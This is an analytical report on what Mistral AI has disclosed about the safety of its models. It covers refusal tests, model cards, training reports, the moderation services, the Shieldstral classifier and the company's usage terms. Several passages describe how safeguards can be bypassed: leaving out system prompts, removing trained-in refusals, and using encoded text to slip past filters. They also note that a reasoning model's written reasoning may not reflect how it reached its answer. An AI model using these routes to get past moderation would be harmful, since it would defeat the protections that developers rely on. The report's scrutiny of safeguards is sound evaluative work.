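The error rates are uncertain because Mistral neither published its test set nor gave its size. Vidgen and colleagues checked five automatic filters, including a Mistral moderation prompt, against their annotators' labels. The most accurate, a prompt for GPT-4, was right 89% of the time, so Mistral's was right no more often than that. Mistral's reported figures imply 97.5% accuracy on its own test set. The tasks differed, since Vidgen's team asked whether a model's answer was unsafe given the request, and their version of Mistral's prompt had 13 categories. Even so, developers had reason to expect more mistakes in practice than Mistral's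 figures implied.

### Mixtral: one warning and two bias tests

Mistral published less about guardrails with its second model, Mixtral 8x7B. This time it warned in the launch post itself, on 11 December 2023, that the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given" unless prompted to ban some outputs. Mistral advised developers who need strong moderation to use such a prompt, but did not report Mixtral's refusal rate with one.

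The post also mentioned preference tuning as a way to add guardrails. This trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that it learns to favour the better kind. Mistral had already used a form of it to make Mixtral's instruct version follow instructions carefully. Mistral could have included refusals among the preferred answers, but Mistral AI's card for the model, *mistralai Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v01*, still describes a "quick demonstration" with no moderation mechanisms, in nearly the same words as the card for Mistral 7B.

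*Mixtral of Experts*, published by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues in January 2024, has no section on guardrails, unlike the earlier Mistral 7B paper. It instead reports results on two bias benchmarks, with Llama 2 70B for comparison.

The first, BBQ, has questions written to expose stereotypes in nine areas, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly and Llama 2 51.5%. The second, BOLD, has 23,679 openings for a model to continue and scores how positive the resulting text is about different groups. Mixtral's text was more positive than Llama 2's on gender, profession and political ideology, equally positive on race and less positive on religious ideology.

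Jiang and colleagues take a smaller spread of BOLD scores within a domain as a sign of less bias. In the caption to their results, they say Mixtral has a smaller spread, but this is true only for gender and religious ideology, and its spread is slightly larger in the other three domains. In the main text, they more accurately describe the variances as similar.

In the paper's introduction, Mistral says the instruct version has reduced bias, but the measurements in the bias section come from the base model. Mistral took them to find flaws that further training could correct. The paper gives no bias scores for the instruct version, so it doesn't show whether that training helped.

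Bias scores don't measure whether a model will help someone do harm. In BBQ a model chooses an answer and in BOLD it continues a text. Neither task includes dangerous requests, so a model could describe every group fairly and still explain how to make a weapon. In Röttger's tests without a system prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused 20 of 25 requests to justify discrimination, but only 13 of 125 questions in the five groups that included requests about drugs, weapons, violence and suicide.

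### Where a system prompt protects

At this stage Mistral relied on the system prompt for protection, and how well that works depends on who controls the prompt. If a company runs a customer-service chatbot on Mistral 7B, its customers can't delete the prompt, and the outside tests give a reasonable idea of how the chatbot would handle blunt harmful requests. The tests don't cover determined attackers, because both teams used short, direct requests in English and didn't try the elaborate wording people use to get around guardrails.

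Someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave the prompt out, and the model then behaves as it did in Röttger's first test. Llama 2's refusals came mainly from training, so it kept refusing when the researchers removed its system prompt, and a user would have to retrain the model to undo this. But Llama 2 also refused many more harmless questions. GPT-4 gave few unsafe answers and few needless refusals, so a better balance was possible, at least in a closed and probably much larger model.

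Mistral later built the same four sentences into its paid service as a setting called `safe_prompt`. When a developer sets it to true, Mistral's software puts the sentences in front of the conversation, so developers don't have to copy the text but still have to turn the setting on. In the documentation, Mistral extends its claim of a perfect refusal record from Mistral 7B to "our models", without giving the number of requests or separate results for each model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced a separate moderation classifier. The company has since deprecated `safe_prompt` and recommends Custom Guardrails, which let developers choose moderation categories and thresholds.

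## What do Magistral's report and the later model pages say about safety?

After Mixtral, Mistral published much more about how it builds its models but little about how they respond to harmful requests. The technical reports *Magistral* (2025), by Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, and *Ministral 3* (2026), by Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, explain the training in detail, but neither contains a refusal rate, a misuse test or a red-teaming result. The model cards for Mistral Large 2, Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4 also contain none of these. The Large 2 card does warn that the model has no moderation mechanisms, but the two later cards omit this warning.

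### Nine models against the checklist

The table applies the seven-item checklist to Mistral's main models from July 2024 to April 2026. Four of the items share one column because their results were the same. "Not stated" means the document in the second column lacks the item. "Not examined" marks documents outside the comparison, which may contain the item. No model is marked "page not found" because Mistral AI's news feed has a launch post for each release, though the comparison doesn't cover those posts.

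| Model | Document | Intended use and limits | Guardrails | Risk tests, outside safety tests, evidence for mitigations, release rule | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | Hugging Face card | Research and non-commercial use | States that there are none | Not stated | Languages only |
| Pixtral 12B (Sept 2024) | Paper | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
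| Mistral Small 3 (Jan 2025) | Hugging Face card | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | Developer documentation | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Magistral (June 2025) | Technical report | Reasoning tasks; lower maths scores outside English | Not stated | Not stated | Size and filtering of the maths and code sets; a few sources |
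| Ministral 3 (Dec 2025) | Technical report | Devices with limited memory and computing power | Not stated | Not stated | Amount of text, but not its sources |
| Mistral Large 3 (Dec 2025) | Hugging Face card | Business uses; three limits on capability | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral Small 4 (March 2026) | Hugging Face card | Uses, but no limits | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
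| Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Hugging Face card | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407* describes Large 2 as a "quick demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune, almost exactly as the Mistral 7B card did ten months earlier. The wording suited a small first model better than this one. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, and Willison notes in *Mistral Large 2* that it beat Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B at code and maths on Mistral's own benchmarks. Willison also quotes the launch post, in which Mistral says it trained the model to hallucinate less and to admit when it lacks an answer. That training concerns reliability, which matters for safety, but a developer can't learn from this claim how the model handles a request for help with a crime.

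### How Mistral trained Magistral

Magistral was Mistral's first reasoning model, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It came in two sizes. Magistral Medium was built on Mistral Medium 3, and Magistral Small on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3. Mistral published only the weights of Magistral Small, under the Apache 2.0 license.

The main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, software scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rastogi and colleagues used only problems whose answers a program can check, namely maths problems that end in a number or an expression and programming problems that come with tests.

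Mistral's team began with 699,000 maths problems and kept 38,000. Removing proofs, multi-part questions and other problems that a program couldn't reliably check left 501,000. Mistral Large 2 then tried each problem 16 times, and the team dropped those it never solved or solved too easily. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest and used it to grade the original set again, because relying on Large 2 alone would have excluded many hard problems as impossible. Where most of the stronger model's answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, the team assumed the key was probably wrong and removed the problem. Similar work on programming contests produced 35,000 code problems.

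The training algorithm was a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek had also used for its reasoning models. The model writes several answers to one problem, and each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average. If four answers score 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.3 and the advantages are 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. For each token, the algorithm tries to maximise

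`min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)`

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. The clip function limits how much changing that probability can increase the objective in one update.

Rastogi and colleagues made five changes to standard GRPO:

- They removed the KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version. They found that the model drifted a long way regardless, and that keeping a second copy of it for comparison was not worth the computing cost.
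- They gave every token in a group equal weight. Standard GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 100-token answer counts 100 times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer.
- They scaled the advantages across a whole minibatch, the set of answers behind one update. Standard GRPO scales them by the spread of scores within each group.
- They raised the upper limit on ρ, keeping it between 1.26 and 1.28 for Magistral Medium. At 1.28, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% before the limit applies. This mainly helps rare tokens, since a token at 90% has no room to grow by 28%, and it keeps the model trying unusual steps.
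- They discarded groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

### The four parts of the reward

The software scored each answer on format, correctness, length and language.

| Part | What the software checked | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One pair of tags around the thinking, then a boxed result (maths) or a code block (programming) | 0.1 if right; otherwise 0 and no further grading |
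| Correctness | The result matches the answer key, or the code passes all 20 randomly chosen tests | +0.9 |
| Length | The answer stays clear of the maximum length | 0, falling gradually to −0.1 near the limit |
| Language | The problem, the thinking and the answer are in the same language | +0.1 |

An answer could therefore earn at most 1.1. The team added the language reward because early versions mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response. They also translated a tenth of the English problems into six other languages. The model could then reason in the user's language, including languages outside those six.

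Mistral trained Magistral Medium to reason using reinforcement learning alone. For Magistral Small, it first fine-tuned Mistral Small 3 on worked solutions from Magistral Medium, then applied reinforcement learning. A tenth of the fine-tuning data was general instruction data, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

### Scores and experiments

| Test (% correct) | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | Magistral Small | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) |
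|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 26.8 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 70.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 29.1 | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 4.4 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

The introduction to the Magistral report describes the improvement on AIME 2024 as nearly 50%. The gain was 46.8 percentage points, which almost tripled the score. When Magistral Medium answered each question 64 times and the team took the most common answer, the score rose to 90%. On translated versions of the test, the model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points below its English result, with the lowest score in Chinese.

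These scores are now of historical interest because newer models have replaced Magistral. Small 4, released in March 2026, combined Mistral's instruct, Magistral and Devstral (coding) lines in one model with a reasoning mode users can switch on or off, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026). The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* reports that Mistral Medium 3.5 then replaced Magistral in Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat.

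The report's ablations, experiments that change one part of the training at a time, have stayed useful longer than its scores. In one, the team trained a 24-billion-parameter model only on maths, and its programming score rose from 22.7% to 38.3%. Training only on code raised its score on the AIME 2024 maths test from 32.2% to 49.7%. Another experiment contradicted DeepSeek's finding that small models gain more from imitating a larger reasoning model than from reinforcement learning alone. Mistral Small 3 scored 65.4% on AIME 2024 with imitation and 65.8% with reinforcement learning, although imitation worked better for code. Using both gave the best AIME result, 70.7%.

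Three ways of scaling the advantages produced no significant difference, but splitting each batch of answers into more than two minibatches made training worse.

Rastogi and colleagues also reported ideas that failed. Giving partial credit for code that passed some of its tests meant discarding only a third as much data, but it lowered the programming score by 2%. A bonus for varied output had unpredictable effects, with variety falling on a maths dataset and growing out of control on a mixed one. The report also explains how the system replaces a model's weights midway through an answer. It documents capabilities in far more detail than the Mistral 7B paper, and another laboratory could learn a good deal from it.

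### The safety content of the Magistral report

The report has no section on guardrails, misuse, limitations or ethics. It gives no refusal rates for either Magistral model or for the models they started from, and it does not describe any red-teaming. It also gives no advice on moderation for developers who download Magistral Small.

A few passages in Magistral's report come close to discussing safety. The section on the KL penalty uses the word "alignment" to mean closeness to the initial model, not good behaviour. The report also prints the full system prompt used in training. The prompt contains instructions to think before answering, summarise the reasoning and use the user's language, but none of the four sentences about care, respect and harmful content that Mistral had recommended for Mistral 7B. The general instruction data for Magistral Small could have included refusals, but the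 report doesn't describe its contents.

The most relevant passage compares other abilities before and after training. From Mistral Medium 3 to Magistral Medium, the score on Mistral's internal test of function calling (using outside software tools) rose from 87.2 to 87.4, and the score for following instructions rose from 86.8 to 87.4. Image understanding stayed about the same or improved, even though the training used only text. The team could have added refusals to this comparison with little effort, since Röttger's 2023 test, for example, has 450 short questions.

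At launch, Mistral also promoted Magistral's visible reasoning as a benefit for regulated industries. Notebookcheck's *Mistral AI launches Magistral, its first AI capable of reasoning* reported that it offered traceability for compliance in finance, law and medicine. The technical report contains no test of whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The training reward doesn't ensure this either, because the software checked the final answer and the language of the reasoning but not whether the steps were sound. A model could earn the full reward for a flawed derivation that ended in the right number. An auditor would need to know how often that occurs before relying on the reasoning as a record.

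### Why training on maths and code leaves refusals uncertain

A refusal could not receive the 0.9 points for correctness, and one without a boxed result would have scored zero, so the training favoured answering. But this effect may have been weak, because models seldom refuse geometry problems and reinforcement learning can discourage only behaviour that occurs during training. Any change in refusals of dangerous requests would have been mostly a side effect, since the same weights produce every kind of answer.

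Mistral's experiments show that such side effects can be large. Training on maths alone improved programming scores by 15.6 points. Side effects can also be harmful. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 and then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2025 score by more than 10 points but lowered the score on the hardest GPQA questions from 72.9% to 71.0%. The missing KL penalty would have discouraged changes to the model's outputs on the training problems, and might have limited changes elsewhere, including in refusals.

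The stable scores for function calling and instruction following are some evidence that refusals may have remained stable too. But instruction following is a poor measure of refusal, because a model that follows ordinary instructions more closely might also follow harmful ones more closely.

It is unclear even whether the training is more likely to make the model safer or less safe. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognize a dangerous request, but also to work out a useful answer to it. The model could therefore refuse as often as before but give more capable help when it complies. Testing this would require giving the model the same harmful requests before and after the training, then grading its answers for refusal and usefulness.

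### Ministral 3: another detailed report

Ministral 3 is a family of small models that Mistral released in December 2025, in sizes of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size has a base, an instruct and a reasoning version. Liu and colleagues made them by shrinking the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. They removed its least important parts to get a 14-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller model to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities, a technique called distillation. They repeated the process to get the 8-billion and 3-billion versions. The training used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.

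The instruct versions then went through two more stages of training. In the first, they were trained on examples, with the larger Mistral Medium 3 as teacher. In the second, each model generated two answers to a prompt, a separate reward model predicted which one people would prefer, and training favoured that answer. An answer that looped endlessly lost automatically. For the reasoning versions, the team reused Magistral's recipe and added a stage in which a language model graded answers to general prompts against short checklists of criteria such as faithfulness to the prompt and response quality.

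Mistral could have taught the models to refuse at any of these stages. The report doesn't disclose whether the prompts included harmful requests or whether the reward model scored refusals higher than compliance. A student model may also learn its teacher's refusals, but only if the training data includes material that triggers them. There are no refusal figures for the teachers either.

Liu and colleagues write that preference training improved the larger reasoning models on "alignment benchmarks". The accompanying chart shows tests of chat quality. On Arena Hard, one of the report's chat tests, the 14-billion-parameter instruct model scored 55.1 and the comparable Qwen3 model 42.7. The higher score means that the instruct model gave better answers to difficult ordinary prompts, but the test doesn't measure how it answers dangerous ones.

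During preference training for the reasoning models, the team removed each answer's thinking section before the reward model scored it, so this stage could not directly penalise harmful material in the thinking. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can read that section. A harm test would therefore have to cover the thinking as well as the final answer, and the report contains no such test of either.

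### The cards for Large 3 and Small 4

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the card for a compressed version of Large 3, lists three problems under "Known Issues / Limitations": dedicated reasoning models can do better at strict reasoning, models designed for images can do better with images, and the model's size makes it difficult to run. All three concern performance or deployment. The card recommends that developers write a system prompt that defines "a clear environment and use case", but it doesn't suggest any wording to prevent harmful output. Red Hat, which hosts a copy, added its own evaluations, which measure only accuracy.

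Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B NVFP4* has even less safety information. It lists suitable uses, including chat assistants, coding agents and research, but has no section on limitations. Its only restriction is that users must not infringe third parties' rights, such as intellectual property rights. The Large 3 card has the same sentence, which doesn't address uses such as fraud or weapons.

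Neither card has the old warning that the model lacks moderation mechanisms. Mistral may have begun training its models to refuse harmful requests, which would have made the warning inaccurate, or it may have just rewritten its template. Developers can't tell which from the cards. The Large 2 card of 2024 was more useful to them on this point because it stated plainly that they had to supply the guardrails.

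### Undisclosed training data

NVIDIA hosts both models and publishes its own cards for them, using a template with fields for the training data's type, collection method, labelling method and properties. In NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025), all four fields read "Undisclosed". The Small 4 card lists the type as text and images and marks the other three undisclosed.

Both cards also have an "Ethical Considerations" section, which NVIDIA rather than Mistral wrote and which is almost identical on the two cards. In it, NVIDIA asks developers to make sure that the model suits their industry and to address unforeseen misuse, but reports no findings about either model.

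NVIDIA's entries match Mistral's stated policy, though they don't prove that Mistral had published nothing elsewhere. Mistral AI says in a help-centre article that it does not disclose its training datasets, to protect its intellectual property and maintain model quality. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, an item-by-item review of disclosures about Mistral Medium 3, likewise found no information on web crawling for training data. Mistral has since released some details about training data, for example in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the smallest Ministral 3 model.

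The policy affects safety as well as copyright, because without a description of the data, outsiders can't check whether Mistral filtered out material on subjects such as making weapons. The Magistral report describes filtering in detail, but only for maths and code problems, which the team selected for difficulty and correct answer keys.

### Medium 3.5 and documents kept elsewhere

Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page on the company's legal site, dates Medium 3.5 to 29 April 2026. Mistral published the Medium 3.5 weights under a modified MIT licence instead of Apache 2.0. The Decoder reports that the licence allows commercial use with exceptions for companies with high revenue, so it restricts who may use the model commercially, not what they may do with it.

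Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* includes the line `safety = "neutral"`. It is part of a sample configuration file for Vibe, Mistral's coding tool, and is not the result of a safety test.

Mistral now also documents its models outside model cards and technical reports. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, another page on the legal site, classifies Large 3 as a general-purpose AI model, a category in EU law, and offers the model's documentation as a zip file. A developer who reads only the Hugging Face card could miss this documentation.

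## Which safety tools and policies did Mistral publish apart from its model reports?

Mistral released three moderation classifiers between November 2024 and August 2026, while its model cards lost the little safety information they had. It also published a usage policy, terms that forbid customers from testing its products for vulnerabilities, and a list of child-safety commitments. The newest classifier, Shieldstral, comes with detailed test results, but these cover only the classifier, not the language model whose output it checks.

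### The hosted moderation services

Mistral AI launched its first moderation service on 7 November 2024, a year after it offered a short system prompt as the guardrail for Mistral 7B. Mistral was already using the service to moderate Le Chat. Developers send it text, which it classifies using nine categories: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, health, finance, law, and personally identifiable information. Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024) reports that the service runs on a fine-tuned version of Ministral 8B, an earlier small model.

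In its tutorial *Explore and learn about Mistral's Moderation service*, Mistral AI singles out the first five categories for close monitoring. The health, finance and law categories are mainly meant to catch unqualified advice from the model itself. The service can classify a single text or the last message of a conversation, taking the earlier messages into account. Mistral trained it on 11 languages.

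Mistral published one performance score per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, measured on an internal test set. The score summarises performance over all possible thresholds. Developers can use it to see which categories the classifier handles best, but not to work out how many harmful messages the service would miss at a particular threshold.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), a documentation entry of a few lines dated 1 March, introduces the successor. The new model is free to use, reads up to 128,000 tokens at a time and also detects jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its guardrails. Mistral calls its performance on long multilingual conversations strong but gives no error rates.

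Both are hosted services, so people who download Mistral's models to keep their data on their own machines would have to send that data to Mistral for checking.

### How Shieldstral scores content

Shieldstral removes that problem. Mistral released its weights on 4 August 2026 under Apache 2.0 and offers no hosted version. The model has 3 billion parameters and fits on one 16 GB graphics card. It checks images as well as text.

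In its launch post, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral AI argues that no single list of harm categories suits every product. Content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool may be harmful on a mental-health platform. Most classifiers are trained on fixed categories, so a developer who needs different ones has to retrain the model. With Shieldstral, the developer writes the policy in plain language and can change it at any time.

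Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe the input, which has three parts besides a fixed system message:

- an instruction, which sets the context and how strict to be
- a query, which is one yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence
- a document, which is the content to judge: a user's message, a model's answer, both together, or an image

The model then makes a single prediction, of whether the next word is "yes" or "no". The software takes the raw values that the model gives the two words, z_yes and z_no, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

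`score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))`

The score is 0.5 if the values are equal, 0.73 if the value for "yes" is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Mistral calls this a safety score, though a high number normally means that the content breaks the policy.

Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a guide for developers, shows that a message's score depends heavily on the query. One test message, an insult followed by a threat, scores 0.998 when the query is about harassment, 0.798 when it is about threats and 0.007 when it is about hate speech against a protected group.

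### How Mistral trained it

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million texts from public datasets, 4.4 million texts that a language model helped to write, and 4.5 million samples with images. The public datasets used incompatible labels, ranging from just "safe" or "unsafe" to long lists of categories. The team converted them into the same instruction, query and document format, varied the wording, and used another language model to find and remove samples that looked mislabelled.

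They also paired the same harmful text with different queries. A text about arson, for instance, gets the answer "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to a question about an unrelated harm. A model trained this way can't succeed just by learning that some texts are generally bad.

The generated samples made the distinctions between the 73 training categories finer. The team gave a language model a harmless text and two similar categories, and asked it to rewrite the text so that it violated only one of them. Images were harder to produce this way, so the team mostly varied the questions about existing images, using about 2,000 phrasings.

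Shieldstral started from the base version of the smallest Ministral 3 model. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and did about as well here as retraining the whole model. They trained one version on the public data alone and another on both the public and generated data. They then merged the first version (30%), the second (60%) and the ordinary instruct model (10%).

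The table gives results on a validation set whose categories the team designed separately from the training categories. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of violations caught. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
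| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The version trained on public data missed more than half of the violations. The generated data fixed that, but then about a quarter of the flags were wrong. Merging brought precision back to slightly above its level with public data alone, but lowered recall somewhat.

### Benchmark results

Mistral compared Shieldstral with ten other classifiers. Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9% on text, the same as OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard. On images it averaged 83.8%, ahead of the next-best model's 77.6%. The following selection comes from the model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

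| Test (F1, %) | Shieldstral (3B) | GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | Nemotron 3.5 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Aegis v2, responses | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| XSTest, responses | 93.5 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 86.9 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 86.1 |

These are good results for such a small model, but Mistral slightly overstates them in its launch post by claiming that Shieldstral matches or beats open models up to seven times its size on text safety, refusal detection, adaptability and images. OpenAI's model scored 0.3 to 3.6 points higher on all three refusal-detection tests, and it scored 94.1% to Shieldstral's 91.3% on the test of adapting to new policies. Shieldstral is faster on these tests because OpenAI's model writes out its reasoning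 before answering.

The adaptability test also deserves some caution because Mistral built it and used language models to write the examples. Mistral took sensible precautions, such as using different models from those that wrote the training data. Even so, 10 of the test's 12 broad areas of harm have a counterpart in the training categories, so most of the test covers familiar harms under new definitions. Some of the lowest scores were for broader questions. Shieldstral scored 92.2% on espionage and 95.3% on terrorism, but 74.4% on "state security", the heading that covers both.

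Language makes a larger difference. In multilingual tests of user prompts, Shieldstral scored 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. Mistral lists Arabic but not Indonesian among the model's 12 supported languages. Shieldstral did much better at judging models' answers, scoring 87.1% in Arabic and 94.1% in Indonesian.

Mistral warns on the model card that coverage is uneven across languages and subjects, that some errors remain in the training labels, and that the model is less reliable on very long documents and on encoded or otherwise disguised text. It trained the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and advises developers to stay within that length. A determined user would try disguised text, but the card gives no figures for how far accuracy falls on it.

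### Choosing a threshold

Developers choose the score threshold above which the software flags content. The default is 0.5. Mistral's guide gives the example of a children's education site that receives a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The request scores 0.531, so the software flags it at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7.

A whole batch of messages shows the cost of each choice. Suppose that a service receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 break its policy, and that the scores fall as follows. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

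| Score | Violations | Acceptable messages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 5 | 800 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15 | 30 |
| Above 0.7 | 70 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses 15 violations and wrongly flags 40 acceptable messages. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 cuts the misses to 5 but raises the false alarms to 100. Raising it to 0.7 doubles the misses to 30 and reduces the false alarms to 10.

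The threshold with the highest F1 isn't necessarily the best one. In this example, F1 is 64% at 0.3, 76% at 0.5 and 78% at 0.7, so the most lenient setting scores highest even though it misses the most harm. A children's site might reasonably prefer 0.3. All of Mistral's published results for Shieldstral use 0.5, so a developer who picks another threshold has to measure the error rates again.

Mistral also describes the scores as calibrated, which usually means that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 really are violations. Calvi and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean matching strictness to each dataset, and they don't report a calibration error. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 9 to 26 percentage points for 13 classifiers, not including Shieldstral. Until someone measures Shieldstral's gap, it is safer to treat its score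 as a ranking than as a probability. Calvi and colleagues also duplicated violating samples to balance the training data, which could make the scores too high on a service where violations are rare.

### The usage policy and the ban on testing

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in effect from 28 November 2025, prohibits illegal activity (including weapons development), child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, hate, threats, encouragement of self-harm, fraud, deliberate misinformation, invasions of privacy and unqualified professional advice. Mistral can suspend or close the accounts of users who break the rules, and promises to report child sexual abuse material to law enforcement.

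The policy covers Le Chat, Mistral AI Studio and other products on Mistral's own platform. It explicitly excludes Mistral's open-source models, as well as products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. Using a downloaded Apache 2.0 model for fraud therefore doesn't violate the policy, though it may be illegal.

Mistral has since added a section on security to its usage policy. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, captured a version dated 11 June 2026 that bans creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities. The clause that ConductAtlas quotes in *Mistral AI Usage Policy* also bans attempts to get around "AI safety filters".

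Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) prohibit users from bypassing moderation or performing "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of the products. The *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), for customers who get the products through cloud companies or resellers, contain the same ban. Neither clause has an exception for good-faith safety research.

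Bans on attacking servers are common, but Mistral's is broad enough to cover an outside researcher who tests the moderation in Le Chat and publishes what it fails to block. Apache 2.0 places no such limit on downloaded weights, so outsiders are free to test Mistral's open models in ways that its contracts forbid for the hosted products.

The partner terms also let customers switch off the output filters that come with some products, but a customer who does so is "solely responsible" for what the model then generates. Mistral reserves the right to monitor use automatically on its own platform, but the partner terms state that it has no access to the customer's data or infrastructure. So it would usually learn of misuse there only if someone reported it.

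### The child-safety commitments

Thorn (2024), a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, announced the Safety by Design principles on 23 April 2024. It had developed them with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Mistral signed the principles, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and three others.

On its *Child abuse prevention* page, Mistral AI promises to keep abuse material out of its training data, red-team its models for the ability to produce it, and detect it in inputs and outputs. The company says it will release models in phases and reassess the ones it already hosts. It also agreed to publish progress reports and include a child-safety section in its model cards.

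The first annual report, in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), covers April 2024 to April 2025. It relies on what the companies told Thorn, which did not audit their answers. Mistral said it had filtered all its training datasets, using its own classifiers to remove every image containing nudity, and had assessed all newly hosted models for their ability to produce material that sexually exploits children. It also described regular internal red-teaming. So Mistral was running at least one kind of risk evaluation in this period, but it published no results and declined to give the accuracy of its classifiers.

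Portnoff and Simpson list several things that Mistral had not yet done:

- detect abuse material in the outputs of its hosted models
- add prevention or deterrence measures to its open models, for which it relied on reports from users
- go back and assess older hosted models that it had not yet tested
- add a child-safety section to its model cards

Mistral said it was waiting for the final details of the EU AI Act before writing the model-card section. Anthropic, which signed the same commitments, told Thorn it had added one during the year. Mistral's later cards for Large 3 and Small 4 have no such section.

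Mistral reported finding no child abuse images among its users' uploads, while Anthropic reported 859 instances. The figures are hard to compare without knowing how many images each company received or how well its detection worked. Mistral had also stopped using Thorn's service for matching uploads against known abuse images, and could not yet say how many text prompts had broken its rules.

As one of its safeguards, Mistral typically gives a new hosted model to 5% of users, watches how it performs and then expands access. This can't work for open weights, because everyone can download the model on the first day.

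### The filter and the model behind it

To predict how much harm will reach users, a developer needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers and how often the filter misses them. Shieldstral missed about 14% of violations on one validation set, Aegis v2. In the 2023 tests by Röttger's team, Mistral 7B Instruct fully complied with 64% of unsafe questions without a system prompt and 3.5% with Mistral's system prompt. If a filter missed 14% of those answers, harmful ones would get through for about 9% of the questions in the first case and 0.5% in the second, an 18-fold difference with the same filter. Mistral's documentation for Shieldstral covers only the filter's miss rate, and the reports and cards for Magistral, Ministral 3, Large 3 and Small 4 don't include how often the models give harmful answers.

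There is a good case for putting the safeguards in a separate filter, because a hospital, a newspaper and a security company have different ideas of what a model should discuss. Each can write its own policy without asking Mistral to retrain anything, and can tighten it the same day if it finds a problem. A model with few built-in refusals is also less likely to refuse legitimate requests. Mistral states the underlying principle in its usage policy, that technology should be as neutral as possible and that users should control the safeguards.

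Like the 2023 system prompt, the filter works only if users have a reason to add it, and someone who downloads the weights to run scams has none. The usage policy doesn't apply to that person and Mistral has no account to close, so the model's own behaviour is the only safeguard left. Users can also remove trained-in refusals, but that takes more effort than leaving out a filter.

Even developers who want a filter would benefit from knowing how the model behaves without one, because they could then judge how strict to make it. Mistral's Shieldstral can already detect refusals, with an F1 of 94.6% on answers to the XSTest questions that Röttger's team wrote. Mistral could use it to count each new model's refusals on that test and publish the rate on the model card.

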